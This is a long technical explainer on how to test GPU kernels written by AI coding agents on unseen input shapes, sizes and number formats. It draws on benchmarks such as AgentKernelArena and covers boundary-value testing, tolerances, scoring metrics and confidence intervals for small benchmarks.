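Silent failures are more dangerous than loud ones once a kernel is in use. A tester has a reference and marks both as wrong, but nobody runs the slow reference alongside a kernel that was written to replace it, so nothing reveals the error. Gao and colleagues point out that a wrong kernel in a language model may corrupt the generated text without raising any exception, and that many models and services may share the same kernel. A loud failure can still take down a service, but the operator can see where to look, and the software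 can switch back to a slower kernel that works.

Silent failures are common in generated kernels. Yang and colleagues classified 683 failures from their benchmark of production shapes. In 365 cases the code did not compile. Of the 318 that compiled, 257 (81%) returned an array of the right shape and dtype but with the wrong values, so they would have gone unnoticed without a reference to compare against.

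Gao and colleagues found a more even split between crashes (63) and incorrect behaviour (53) among their 300 reports from libraries that people already use. The second figure probably understates silent failures, since someone has to notice a wrong answer before reporting it.

Some faults don't change the output. *LARK* (2026) describes a system that checks generated kernels with machine-verified proofs. It reports that the system rejected a softmax kernel from llm.c, a project for training language models in C and CUDA, because of a data race, in which threads accessed the same memory without a guaranteed order. The program discards the affected value, so the output is correct and no comparison with a reference can find the fault. Du and colleagues mention the case of a kernel that writes past the end of an array but happens to hit unused memory. Testing at more shapes may reveal such a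 write if it damages data that matters, but a correct output does not prove that the kernel left other data unchanged.

### Why code written from scratch has more room for assumptions

A PyTorch program can compute a softmax in one line, which specifies the operation and the axis. An agent that translates this line into HIP has to make many more decisions, such as how many threads share a row, how much on-chip memory to reserve, how many blocks to launch and what to do with leftover columns. Often the only concrete sizes it has are those in the visible test cases. Younesian and colleagues found that agents working from scratch frequently took buffer sizes, thread-block dimensions and loop bounds from those cases.

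An agent that edits a working kernel starts with most of these decisions already made. If the original handles 37 columns correctly and the agent changes only the number of threads per block, the line that fills the empty positions stays the same. The edit can still introduce a dependence on size, but only in the code it changes. Younesian and colleagues give this as the reason edited HIP kernels lost correctness on unseen inputs less often than HIP kernels written from PyTorch code.

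The comparison is fairly well controlled because both groups of tasks cover the same 24 operations. AMD's team used a language model to help generate the starting kernels for the editing tasks, then reviewed them by hand. The explanation is still an interpretation, because the team did not count the assumptions in each kernel or vary how much of the original code an agent could replace.

Editing offers less protection when the agent rewrites most of the kernel. Younesian and colleagues label KDLoss as an editing task, but its 28.9x speedup suggests that the agent replaced most of the original code. They also say that Triton's block structure keeps edits general, because the programmer works with whole blocks and leaves much of the detail to the compiler. But count_expert_tokens was also a Triton edit, and it failed because the agent added a function that had its own size restriction.

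## How unseen shapes, sizes and data types are chosen

AMD's test exposed the KDLoss kernel's limit of 32 channels because one of the unseen configurations had 37. The kernel would have passed if every configuration had used 32 or fewer. A test on unseen inputs can only find faults that those inputs trigger. Some benchmarks have a language model write the inputs, some use fixed lists of awkward sizes, and one takes them from traces of running services.

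### Eight configurations per task, written by a model

Younesian and colleagues had a coding agent, Cursor Agent with Claude Opus 4.6, write the new configurations. For each of AgentKernelArena's 196 tasks, the agent read the kernel's source code and existing tests, then wrote eight configurations, for a total of 1,568 across six categories.

| Category | AMD's rule or example | A fault it can expose |
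|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A batch of 1, or a dimension equal to the block size | Code that needs more than one item |
| Larger | The main dimension grows two to four times or more | Fixed capacity, rounding errors that build up |
| Smaller | The main dimension shrinks two to four times or more | A launch with no blocks |
| Awkward alignment | 37, 131 or 4,003 | Wrong padding, misaligned loads |
| Lopsided | 1 by 65,536 | A row too long for on-chip memory |
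| Production-like | Shapes from real transformer models | Failures that users would meet |

The categories overlap, since a 1 by 65,536 input is also a batch of one. Each configuration has a category label, but AMD's team published no failure rates by category, so readers can't tell which of the six categories exposes the most faults.

AMD keeps the configurations private to avoid contaminating future evaluations, but publishes the script that generates them. Other researchers can repeat the procedure, though a language model may write eight different configurations the next time, so their test would be similar but not identical.

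The generator was Cursor Agent with claude-4.6-opus-high. The paper calls this setup "distinct from the agents evaluated in the main results", but its list of model identifiers shows the same agent with the same identifier among those tested. Claude Code also ran with Opus 4.6. However, the generator worked in separate sessions, and its output did not affect the reported speedups.

Using Opus 4.6 to write both the tests and some of the kernels could bias the comparison. Its kernels may be more likely to handle the inputs it includes in the tests, while another model's kernel might handle different inputs that the tests never try. If Opus 4.6 leaves out some kind of input, the tests will miss failures on that kind for every agent.

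The inputs a model overlooks when writing code only partly overlap with those it overlooks when choosing tests. Opus 4.6 wrote the KDLoss kernel and the recurrent kernel that failed on unseen inputs, and it also chose 37 as a test size, which its own code could not handle. But these failures give no information about inputs that it overlooked in both tasks.

A second model could write another eight configurations for each task, and a tester could then compare which kernels fail on each set. According to AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026), users of the released tool can choose Claude Code, Codex or Cursor to generate the inputs. A second model may still leave gaps, because all six categories describe sizes and none requires a different number format, memory layout or range of values.

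### Testing at the edges

Boundary-value testing is a much older way to choose inputs. Sarkar traces it to *The Art of Software Testing*, a 1979 book by Glenford Myers. The tester divides each input's range into intervals within which the program should treat every value the same way, then tests values at and around the boundaries between intervals. Faults tend to cluster there because a mistake such as writing "less than" instead of "at most" affects only the boundary value.

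Suppose a softmax kernel processes each row in blocks of 256 columns. Widths from 1 to 256 need one block and widths from 257 to 512 need two, so the tester tries 1, 255, 256, 257, 512 and 513. A kernel that rounds the number of blocks down passes at 256 and 512 and fails at the other four.

Some edges come from the input contract, such as the smallest and largest allowed width. Others come from the code and can move when the code changes. AMD's generator read the original kernel and could find its block size, but the agent under test may change that size, as the agent in the logged session did. If the block size grows from 64 to 128, a test at 65 no longer falls just past an edge, and 129, which now does, goes untested.

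Sizes one below and one above several powers of two cover most of the block sizes an agent might choose. Sarkar's list of boundary sizes for kernels also includes 1 and prime numbers. Whether a size is prime makes little difference for power-of-two blocks, because any odd size above 1 leaves the last block partly filled. With blocks of 64, for example, 4,003 columns leave 35 in the last block, and 4,005 columns, which is not a prime number, leave 37. Primes help when the code works in groups of an odd number, such as three.

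### Seven ways to choose inputs, compared

In June 2026, Sarkar compared seven strategies for choosing test inputs on the same 26 small kernels, 16 correct and 10 with planted bugs. Each kernel ran eight times under each strategy, for a total of 1,456 cases, all on one NVIDIA RTX 3060. The default strategy mixes regular and boundary sizes, uses each kernel's usual number formats, and draws values evenly between −10 and 10. Each of the other six changes one of these choices.

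| Strategy | Change from the default | Cases with a bug that failed (of 80) | False alarms on correct kernels (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 57 (71%) | 0 |
| Boundary | Widths of 1, 3 and 7 | 62 (78%) | 0 |
| Regular | Widths of 128, 256 and 512 | 51 (64%) | 0 |
| FP32 only | One number format | 59 (74%) | 0 |
| FP16 only | One number format | 59 (74%) | 3 (2%) |
| NaN-injected | 5% of values become NaN, infinity or zero | 75 (94%) | 93 (73%) |
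| Extreme values | Zeros, tiny and huge numbers, infinities and NaN | 99% | 120 (94%) |

The third column gives the percentage of runs in which the bug was caught. Five of the ten faulty kernels, including one with a missing square root, failed in all eight runs under every strategy, so they account for 40 of the 80 runs in each row. The bugs in the other five kernels depend on the input. Boundary widths caught these bugs in 22 of 40 runs (55%), twice as many as regular widths (11 runs, 28%), and the default mix caught them in 17 (43%).

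The two softmax padding bugs account for more than the whole gap. Tests at boundary widths caught them in 13 of 16 runs, while tests at regular widths never caught them.

Boundary widths did worse than the default mix on one bug, in an attention kernel. Attention is the operation a language model uses to weigh other tokens in its text. It computes a score for each token and divides it by √D, where D is the length of the vectors it compares, before applying softmax. The faulty kernel leaves out the division. The default mix caught this bug in four of eight runs, and boundary widths caught it in two.

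Sarkar lists the missing division among the bugs that depend on the size of the values. When the entries lie between −10 and 10, scores typically differ by tens even after the division. Softmax then gives almost all the weight to one token whether or not the kernel divides, so the outputs often agree. Inputs with very small dimensions can also hide the bug. With only one token, softmax returns 1 for any score, and if D is 1, the division changes nothing. But the difference is just two runs out of eight, which could easily be chance.

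### Why extreme values raised so many false alarms

NaN, short for "not a number", is what a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. It spreads through later arithmetic, so when a row contains a NaN, a correct softmax and the reference both return NaN for the whole row. Correct kernels failed in 120 of 128 cases because Sarkar's checker rejected any output containing a NaN, even when the reference had one in the same place.

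The same problem undermines the 99% figure. If correct kernels fail 94% of the time because of the check alone, faulty kernels would probably fail about as often, or in about 75 of the 80 cases, even if the extreme values never exposed a bug. Sarkar acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two causes, and plans to change the checker to accept a NaN that also appears in the reference. Until then, he recommends boundary sizes for the pass-or-fail test, and extreme values only for kernels that have already failed or that a person is reviewing. A tester could also leave out NaN and infinity but keep the very large and very small finite numbers.

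The ablation is weaker evidence for using boundary sizes alone. Its boundary widths were all tiny, and it included no bug like the fixed limits in Feedforward and KDLoss. Tests at sizes 1, 3 and 7 would have missed those limits, which an ordinary size of 128 would have caught. A good set of unseen inputs needs both small, awkward sizes and large ones.

Some benchmarks vary the input values but not the shapes. *KernelBench-Verified* applies four fixed transformations to the standard inputs, one of which leaves them unchanged. The standard test draws numbers between 0 and 1, so a kernel that works only for positive numbers can pass. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones as they are, so a kernel that just copied its input would pass. *KernelBench-Verified* keeps the shapes fixed because it treats specialising to one shape as a legitimate optimisation.

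### Combining sizes, formats and axes

KernelGenBench combines fixed lists of shapes, data types and axes to get its 18 softmax cases. Across the two axes, softmax sums over lengths of 1, 256 (twice), 4,096, 200 and 2,560. A kernel with power-of-two blocks must pad at 200 and 2,560, so these cases can expose a padding bug. But every length except 1 is a multiple of eight, so a kernel that wrongly assumes lengths are multiples of four could still pass.

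For other operations, Zang and colleagues include more awkward sizes. The general list for operations that sum along an axis includes a 200 by 40,999 by 3 array. Softmax uses the list for smaller tests, which has 2,560 in place of 40,999. One list of vector lengths contains 33, 81, 273 and 1,041, each 17 more than a power of two. The benchmark also uses arrays with up to five dimensions and varies how they are stored in memory, for instance by placing neighbouring elements of a row apart from each other.

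Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. The matrix product described earlier has 6,000 configurations with only ten values for each size. Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires that for any two parameters, every pair of their values occurs together in at least one test. Nine of KernelGenBench's 18 softmax cases are enough:

| Shape | FP16 | FP32 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
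| 1 by 256 | Axis 0 | Axis 1 | Axis 0 |
| 4,096 by 256 | Axis 1 | Axis 0 | Axis 1 |
| 200 by 2,560 by 3 | Axis 0 | Axis 1 | Axis 0 |

Every shape occurs with every dtype, and each shape and each dtype occurs with both axes. At least nine tests are needed, because there are nine pairs of shape and dtype. For the matrix product, the minimum is 10 × 10 = 100 tests instead of 6,000. At one second each, those 100 tests would take less than two minutes.

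Pairwise coverage can miss a fault that needs three particular values at once. A kernel that fails only in BF16, on the 4,096 by 256 shape and along axis 0 would pass all nine tests. Most of the six AgentKernelArena failures seem to depend on a single size or format. The Triton kernel that did not compile failed only when boolean values were combined with zero padding. Pairwise coverage catches such faults, but varying one parameter at a time can miss them. Six failures are too few to show how often a fault depends on three conditions.

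Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *AutoKernel*, describe a system in which an agent rewrites a kernel hundreds of times overnight and a fixed script checks every version. The script has five stages, and a kernel that fails one stage goes no further:

1. It runs the kernel once on a small input, such as a 128 by 128 matrix.
2. It runs 8 to 10 shapes in three dtypes.
3. It tries difficult values, such as softmax rows filled with large identical numbers.
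4. It runs the same input three times and requires identical bits each time, which can reveal data races.
5. It tries sizes of 1,023, 1,537 and 4,097.

For matrix products, the second stage seems unlikely to catch errors in handling the part of a matrix left over after it is divided into blocks, although Jaber and Jaber say it does. The eight shapes they list range from 128 by 128 by 128 to 4,096 by 11,008 by 4,096, and every dimension is a multiple of 128, so power-of-two blocks of up to 128 leave nothing over. Those errors have to be caught in the fifth stage, which uses three odd sizes.

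The whole check takes about 30 seconds, so covering several shapes and formats can be quick. But agents in both AutoKernel and KernelGenBench can run the checks while they work, so none of these inputs are unseen. Testing on unseen inputs would require withholding some of them from the agents.

### Shapes from production traces

Testing boundary sizes is a good way to find bugs, but users may rarely send such inputs. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether generated kernels could replace those that a company already runs, so they took the shapes for their benchmark, Atrex-Bench, from Alibaba's services. Their tracing tool attaches to a running service and records the operation that launched each kernel and the dimensions it used. They collected 1,303 profiles from about 20 deployed models.

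The raw traces contain many near-duplicates. Yang and colleagues left unchanged the dimensions that a model's design fixes, such as the length of its internal vectors. They grouped the dimensions that change with each request, such as the number of tokens, into ranges that run from a single token to long prompts. Where a trace did not record the dimensions, they took the fixed ones from the deployment settings and used typical values for the rest. This produced 440 shapes, with between 3 and 56 per operation.

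The work these shapes require ranges from about 15,000 arithmetic operations for one single-token shape to about 400 billion for one large-batch shape. A kernel tuned for one extreme may be slow at the other, so traced shapes are especially useful for testing speed.

Shapes taken from traces are less suited to finding rare failures. If 1,000 and 1,037 tokens fall into the same range, one shape may stand for both, and a kernel that fails only at 1,037 can pass. A trace also contains only shapes that have already been used. If a company deploys a new model with 60 experts, its traces may come only from older models whose expert counts were all powers of two.

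Agents in Atrex-Bench can read the list of shapes, so it doesn't test them on unseen inputs either. But Yang and colleagues plan to refresh the shapes as Alibaba's workloads change. Shapes that first appear after an agent has finished its kernel would make a realistic unseen test, since nobody could have tuned the kernel to them.

### Number formats need their own tolerances

AMD's *AgentKernelArena release notes* (2026) describe the released tool as testing "kernel generalization on unseen shapes". The tool's documentation doesn't mention data types, and whether the tool can vary them depends on where it inserts the new inputs.

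For the 118 tasks from vLLM, a system for running language models, the tool replaces a list called TEST_SHAPES. In the example Younesian and colleagues publish, this list contains only pairs of dimensions, so replacing it can't change the data type. For the 30 tasks from ROCmBench, a set of Triton kernels for AMD chips, the tool replaces the test's parameters, which could include a data type. For the 48 HIP tasks, it replaces the function that creates the input arrays, which could give them a different data type.

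The tool could vary data types in at least some tasks, but AMD doesn't report that it did. The four published failures on unseen configurations all involved shapes or sizes, and the FP8 failure of moe_gemm came from the ordinary tests. AMD's results therefore provide evidence about unseen shapes and sizes, but little about unseen data types.

Sarkar's ablation doesn't fill this gap. Testing only in FP32 or only in FP16 caught 59 of 80 cases, two more than the default mix, but none of the planted bugs he describes was specific to a format. A kernel that keeps its running total in FP16 would have been a better test. Sarkar also observes that benchmarks rarely test FP16 and BF16 when a task lists FP32.

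Adding a format to a test means choosing a tolerance for it. The table shows how far an output may differ from a correct value of 1. The first row gives the distance from 1 to the next number the format can represent. The AutoKernel row includes only an absolute tolerance because Jaber and Jaber don't give a relative one.

| | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the next number | 0.00000012 | 0.00098 | 0.0078 |
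| PyTorch defaults | 0.000011 | 0.0010 | 0.016 |
| KernelGenBench | 0.00011 | 0.0011 | 0.016 |
| AutoKernel | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Atrex-Bench | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A correct BF16 kernel can easily round to the number next to the one in the reference, a difference of 0.0078, and would then fail under KernelGenBench's FP32 tolerance. Using the BF16 tolerance for FP32 would accept errors of more than 1%, over 100,000 times the distance between neighbouring FP32 numbers, and could miss a kernel that does much of its arithmetic in a less precise format.

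Yang and colleagues state one tolerance for all 30 operations, which use five formats. It is wide enough to hide an ordinary bug. The zero-padded softmax is off by 0.021 on the row (1, 2, 3), and Atrex-Bench's tolerance would allow 0.043. The same tolerance may be too strict for FP8. If the output is in the common FP8 format, rounding 1 up to the next number the format can represent gives an error of 0.125, about twice the allowed 0.06.

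AMD adjusts the tolerance by task and data type, but individual tasks can still have a fixed tolerance. In the published example, which normalises the rows of a matrix, both tolerances are 0.01, and the instructions specify them for FP16. A tester who adds FP32 or FP8 inputs to that task also has to change the comparison.

Running a kernel that is known to be correct helps to show whether a tolerance is too strict. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a checker that rejects many kernels which an earlier test had accepted, and reports that 39.5% of them are broken in ways that would be unacceptable at any tolerance. The checker also accepts a kernel that the paper separately shows to be correct using 64-bit arithmetic, which suggests that the checker isn't just too strict. One correct kernel can't rule out false alarms on other operations, so a tester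 needs a known-correct kernel for each operation and format.

### Eight configurations for a softmax kernel

Suppose a contract requires softmax along the rows of a matrix with 1 to 65,536 rows, 1 to 65,536 columns and at most 16,777,216 elements. The values are finite and the format is FP32, FP16 or BF16. As in the earlier example, the agent has seen two shapes, 64 by 256 and 4,096 by 1,024, in FP32 and BF16. A tester could choose these eight unseen configurations:

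| Configuration | Category | Reason | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 3, FP16 | Smaller | A kernel that rounds the number of blocks down launches none | 3 |
| 64 by 257, FP32 | Boundary | One column more than a visible width | 16,448 |
| 64 by 37, BF16 | Awkward alignment | 27 empty positions in a block of 64, and seven rows in eight start at a misaligned address | 2,368 |
| 131 by 4,003, FP16 | Awkward alignment | A long sum in a format with limited precision | 524,393 |
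| 16,384 by 1,024, BF16 | Larger | Four times as many rows as the larger visible shape | 16,777,216 |
| 1 by 65,536, FP32 | Lopsided | One row takes 256 kilobytes, four times the shared on-chip memory of an MI300X compute unit | 65,536 |
| 8 by 32,000, BF16 | Production-like | Next-token probabilities for eight requests to a model with 32,000 possible tokens | 256,000 |
| 4,096 by 1,024, FP16 | Unseen format | The agent has seen the shape, so a failure points to the format | 4,194,304 |

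The last configuration fits none of AMD's six categories. Without it, every FP16 input would also have a new shape, so if a kernel failed only in FP16, the tester could not tell whether the data type or the shape was responsible. The production-like shape is an educated guess, and a tester with access to traces should use a real shape from them instead.

The tester pairs each format with at least one width that is a power of two and one that is not. Otherwise, the choice of format depends on the fault being tested for. For example, if the kernel leaves the 257th column out of its sum but still writes an output for it, every output is about 0.4% too large. PyTorch's BF16 tolerance would accept that error, so the tester uses FP32 for a width of 257.

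The 4,003-column row is in FP16 because a kernel might keep its running total in that format and lose small terms to rounding. For normally distributed values, the correct total is typically around 180. Once an FP16 total passes 128, about 80% of the terms are too small to change it, so the final total is too low.

Most outputs in the 65,536-column row are so small that zeros in their place would pass KernelGenBench's absolute tolerance. This row therefore needs a stricter check, such as a smaller tolerance or an added requirement that the outputs sum to one.

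All eight configurations satisfy the contract. No matrix has more than 65,536 rows or columns, the largest has exactly the maximum number of elements allowed, and the contract lists all three formats. The contract doesn't allow rows containing NaN or matrices with no columns, though both would be interesting edge cases.

Before using the set, the tester runs a known-correct softmax kernel on all eight inputs. If it fails, the tolerance or the reference may be wrong. AMD has had such a problem with two of its own tasks, InnerProd and MaskedLanguageModel, and the release notes list a fix for the accuracy of large sums in both.

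The right test set depends on the contract. If the task were to speed up the Triton tutorial's softmax kernel without extending its contract, the tester would have to drop the 65,536-column row on any GPU where it doesn't fit in on-chip memory. If the contract covered only the four configurations the agent had seen, all eight in this set would be outside it.

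## How the unseen-input test is run and scored

Besides choosing eight configurations, the tester has to decide what to compare the agent's kernel with, which programs to count, and how to average the speedups. AgentKernelArena is a good example because AMD's team has published most of these choices.

In 24 of its 196 tasks, the agent speeds up an existing HIP kernel. In 148 it speeds up an existing Triton kernel, and in the other 24 it writes a HIP kernel from PyTorch code. Younesian and colleagues tested Cursor Agent with five models, Claude Code with two, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with one. Each of these eight pairings attempted every task three times on an MI300X, for a total of 4,704 sessions over ten days in April 2026. The team lists the dates for each pairing because vendors can update a model without changing its name.

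The benchmark's ordinary score does not include results on unseen inputs. According to AMD's *AgentKernelArena configuration and API reference* (2026), a kernel earns 20 points for compiling, 100 for passing the correctness check, and points equal to 100 times its speedup. The Feedforward kernel that ran 9.6 times as fast as PyTorch would therefore earn 1,080 points, even though it stops with an error at 64 rows. The unseen-input test is a separate script that the tester starts by hand after a run, and it writes its results to separate files.

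### Two copies of each task

For each task, the script works through the following steps:

1. It makes two copies of the task's workspace. One gets the original code, and the other gets the agent's finished kernel.
2. It inserts the same unseen configurations into the tests of both copies.
3. It compiles the code in each copy.
4. It runs each copy on the unseen configurations and compares the outputs with the reference.
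5. It times the code that passed.

The script checks both kernels against the reference, so the original can fail too.

The timing rules matter because some kernels finish in microseconds. AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* (2026) describes two common methods, both starting with ten untimed runs. For HIP kernels, the script then times 100 runs together and divides by 100. For Triton kernels, it records a sequence of launches that takes about a millisecond, replays it 100 times and averages the results, which removes most of the time spent launching each kernel from the host computer. AMD lists the second method as new in its July 2026 release, so the April results for Triton may include more launch time.

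### The four outcomes

Each task ends in one of four outcomes.

| Original code | Agent's code | AMD's label | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | both_pass | The agent's code still works on the new inputs |
| Passes | Fails | opt_regression | The agent's code fails where the original works |
| Fails | Fails | both_fail | The inputs may be outside the original's contract |
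| Fails | Passes | opt_improvement | The agent's code handles more inputs than the original |

Younesian and colleagues set aside the tasks in which the original kernel fails, because they consider those configurations beyond what it was designed for. For example, if a test gave the Triton tutorial's softmax kernel a row too long for on-chip memory, it would be unfair to blame an agent whose faster version fails there too.

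But an original kernel can also fail because it has a bug. AMD has since corrected a GELU implementation in the benchmark that computed ReLU instead. If a task's original kernel has a bug like that, the agent's score on the main measure of correctness is the same whether it keeps the bug or fixes it.

### Conditional correctness and seen-pass retention

The main measure is conditional correctness:

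P(agent's code correct | original correct) = both pass / (both pass + agent's code regresses).

This formula uses only results on unseen configurations, so it can't distinguish a kernel that worked on seen configurations but failed on unseen ones from a kernel that never worked. Seen-pass retention separates the two cases because it is calculated only over programs that were correct on seen configurations, as the share that were also correct on unseen ones.

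Suppose an agent attempts 24 tasks, and the original code passes the unseen test in all of them. The agent's code passes on seen inputs in 17 tasks and fails on them in the other seven. Of the 17 programs that pass, 14 also pass on unseen inputs.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on seen inputs | 17/24 | 71% |
| Conditional correctness | 14/24 | 58% |
| Seen-pass retention | 14/17 | 82% |

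The 58% estimates how often the agent delivers a kernel that works on new inputs, so it may matter most to someone choosing an agent. The 82% is the relevant figure for someone who already has a kernel that passed its visible tests.

A second agent might pass all 24 tasks on seen inputs and 14 on unseen ones. Its conditional correctness would be 58%, the same as the first agent's, but its seen-pass retention would also be 58%. Its failures would be more dangerous because the ordinary tests would miss all ten of its bad kernels, while they reject seven of the first agent's ten.

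Younesian and colleagues don't say whether they exclude programs that had already failed on seen inputs, and AMD's guide to the tool doesn't mention this step. Their published numbers imply that they included those programs. For HIP kernels that Cursor Agent with GPT-5.4 wrote from PyTorch code, they report 8 to 11 regressions per run out of 24 tasks, and a "retention" of 54% to 67%. These percentages are 13/24 and 16/24, so the denominator includes every task.

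Yet about seven of this agent's 24 kernels in each run did not compile, usually because they lacked the entry point that lets Python load them. Excluding those seven would leave at most 17 programs, and 8 to 11 failures among 17 would give a retention of only 35% to 53%. A missing entry point breaks a kernel for every input, so roughly seven of the "regressions" in each run were probably programs that had never worked, and the paper's "retention" here is conditional correctness.

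### What counts as the original when there is no kernel

When an agent writes a kernel from PyTorch code, there is no earlier kernel to compare it with. AMD's *Run an experiment in AgentKernelArena* (2026) explains that in these tasks the framework times the PyTorch code as the baseline. If the unseen-input test does the same, the PyTorch code is both the baseline and the reference for correct output, so its output can't be scored as wrong, though it could still crash or run out of memory.

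The condition "original correct" then excludes almost nothing, so conditional correctness is the share of all tasks that the agent's code passes. The published figures fit this reading. The lowest for this type of task is 59.7%, or 43 passes out of 72 (three runs of 24 tasks), and the highest is 90.3%, or 65 out of 72.

Some original HIP kernels seem to have failed. The lowest conditional correctness for editing them is 93.6%, and no whole number of passes out of 72 gives that percentage. The two types of task cover the same 24 operations, but their scores probably don't cover exactly the same ones. An editing task is left out of the score when the original kernel fails, but the task of writing that operation from scratch still counts. A stricter comparison would score both types only on operations whose original HIP kernel passes.

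### One failed configuration fails the task

A kernel that fails on one of the eight configurations in the unseen-input test presumably fails the whole task. The test uses the same pipeline as the ordinary evaluation, where Younesian and colleagues require a correct output on every configured shape, and AMD's result files have a single correctness field per task. *FastKernels* (2026), a benchmark that compares generated kernels with production ones, also counts an operation as correct only if every case passes.

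In the example with 24 tasks, suppose that each of the three kernels that broke failed on just one configuration. The 17 kernels that worked on seen inputs then pass 133 of their 136 unseen cases, or 98%, but only 14 of the 17, or 82%, pass every case. The lower figure is the better guide to whether a kernel meets its contract, since a softmax that is wrong at 37 columns is defective even if it is right at seven other sizes. A benchmark can report both, because the higher figure shows that the failures are narrow.

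The score by task also depends on how many configurations the test includes. If a kernel fails on a random 5% of inputs, the probability that it passes is 0.95^5, or 77%, on a test with five configurations and 0.95^8, or 66%, on a test with eight. AMD's example task has five visible shapes and eight unseen configurations, so such a kernel would be more likely to fail the unseen test even if its configurations were no harder. Part of the difference between seen and unseen results can therefore come from the number of configurations, and using the same number in both tests would remove this effect.

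If the same rule applies to the original code, a single configuration that the original fails removes the whole task from conditional correctness. Suppose the original softmax kernel fails only on a row of 65,536 columns, and the agent's version handles that row but fails at 37 columns. The task counts as both_fail, which hides both the agent's new bug and its improvement. Scoring each configuration separately would record one regression and one improvement.

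### Measuring how much speed survives

For tasks in which both copies pass, Younesian and colleagues define the generalisation gap as

(seen speedup − unseen speedup) / seen speedup = 1 − (unseen speedup / seen speedup).

The ratio on the right is speed retention. If an agent's kernels are on average four times as fast as the originals on seen inputs and three times as fast on unseen ones, the gap is 0.25 and speed retention is 75%. If they are instead five times as fast on unseen inputs, the gap is −0.25 and speed retention is 125%. The paper's text gives such gains as positive percentages, although its formula makes them negative.

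A kernel that fails on unseen inputs has no meaningful unseen speedup, so the measure excludes it. The seen and unseen means must therefore both cover only the kernels that pass on unseen inputs. Suppose three kernels have seen speedups of 2, 2 and 20, and one of the slower two fails on unseen inputs while the others keep their speed. The seen mean over all three is 8 and the unseen mean over the remaining two is 11, an apparent gain of 38% even though no kernel became faster.

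The paper's definition avoids this problem if both means include only tasks where both copies pass. However, the paper's chart plots unseen speedups against the "original-run mean speedup", and it is unclear from the caption whether that mean excludes kernels that later failed.

Another way to handle failures is to combine correctness and speed in one measure. *FastKernels* reports how many kernels are correct and exceed a given speedup over the production version. A tester could make the same count on seen and unseen inputs. Kernels that broke would then count as misses instead of being left out.

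Speed retention can also change for reasons unrelated to how narrowly the agent tuned its code. Suppose every run has a fixed overhead of 10 microseconds, and on a visible input the original code computes for 90 microseconds and the agent's kernel for 20. The speedup is 100/30, or 3.3. On an input a tenth of the size, the computation takes 9 and 2 microseconds, so the speedup is 19/12, or 1.6. Speed retention is 48%, though the agent's code does the computation 4.5 times as fast in both cases. On an input ten times the size of the visible one, the speedup would be 910/210, or 4.3, and retention would be 130%.

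To find out whether a kernel is poorly tuned for a new shape, a tester could have an agent optimise a second kernel for that shape and compare the two. That would take much more work than the two-copy test, which compares the agent's kernel only with the original.

### How a few large speedups move the average

In a separate trial on 20 HIP tasks, Younesian and colleagues measured a mean speedup of 9.04 and a median of 3.03 for GEAKv3, AMD's kernel-optimising agent. The two fastest kernels each had a speedup of at least 38.81, so they made up about 43% or more of the sum of all 20 speedups.

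Outliers like these can make the generalisation gap misleading. Suppose nine kernels have a seen speedup of 2 and a tenth has a seen speedup of 40. The table shows two ways their speedups might change on unseen inputs. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten speedups, so halving any one of them lowers the mean by the same factor.

| Change on unseen inputs | Gap from the ordinary mean | Gap from the geometric mean |
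|---|---|---|
| The fastest kernel drops from 40 to 20 | 34% | 7% |
| The other nine drop from 2 to 1 | 16% | 46% |

In the second row, nine of the ten kernels have lost all of their advantage, yet the gap calculated from ordinary means is smaller than when a single kernel slowed down. Younesian and colleagues report both geometric and ordinary means for seen inputs, but their formula for the gap uses ordinary means. Listing each kernel's change would show whether the loss came from one kernel or from most of them.

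Within each task, AMD's evaluator normally calculates a speedup for every test case and averages them with equal weight. If the agent's kernel cuts a small case from 0.01 to 0.002 milliseconds and leaves a large one at 10 milliseconds, the speedups are 5 and 1, so the average is 3 even though the total time barely changes. Equal weights keep large inputs from dominating the result, but a tester who wants to predict savings in a running service should weight each input shape by how often it occurs and how long the original kernel takes on it.

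### What 24 tasks can establish

With only 24 tasks, one more success or failure moves conditional correctness by about four percentage points. A confidence interval shows how precisely the result estimates the agent's success rate on similar tasks. If k of n programs pass and p = k/n, the 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

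| Result | Percentage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional correctness, 14 of 24 | 58% | 39% to 76% |
| Seen-pass retention, 14 of 17 | 82% | 59% to 94% |
| A perfect score, 24 of 24 | 100% | 86% to 100% |
| A larger set, 141 of 148 | 95% | 91% to 98% |

The last row has as many tasks as AMD's Triton set, and its interval is much narrower.

The more familiar interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which treats the error as normally distributed. For 24 passes out of 24, it has zero width, which would mean the agent never fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of different sizes and found these intervals unreliable on small ones. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model's success rate.

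Another common method is the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the results. It has the same problem with a perfect score, since every new sample is also perfect. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. Many benchmarks give no interval. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

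Running each task three times adds less information than running three times as many tasks, because attempts at the same task, such as a softmax kernel, are likely to succeed or fail together. For an agent that passes 42 of 72 attempts, the interval for the pass rate would be 47% to 69% if all the attempts were independent. If the three attempts at each task always had the same result, the interval would be 39% to 76%, the same as with one attempt per task.

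The truth is usually somewhere between these extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which widen the interval more when related results agree more closely. This correction is useful for large benchmarks, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the resulting intervals are also unreliable when the sample is small, and they suggest a Bayesian model instead.

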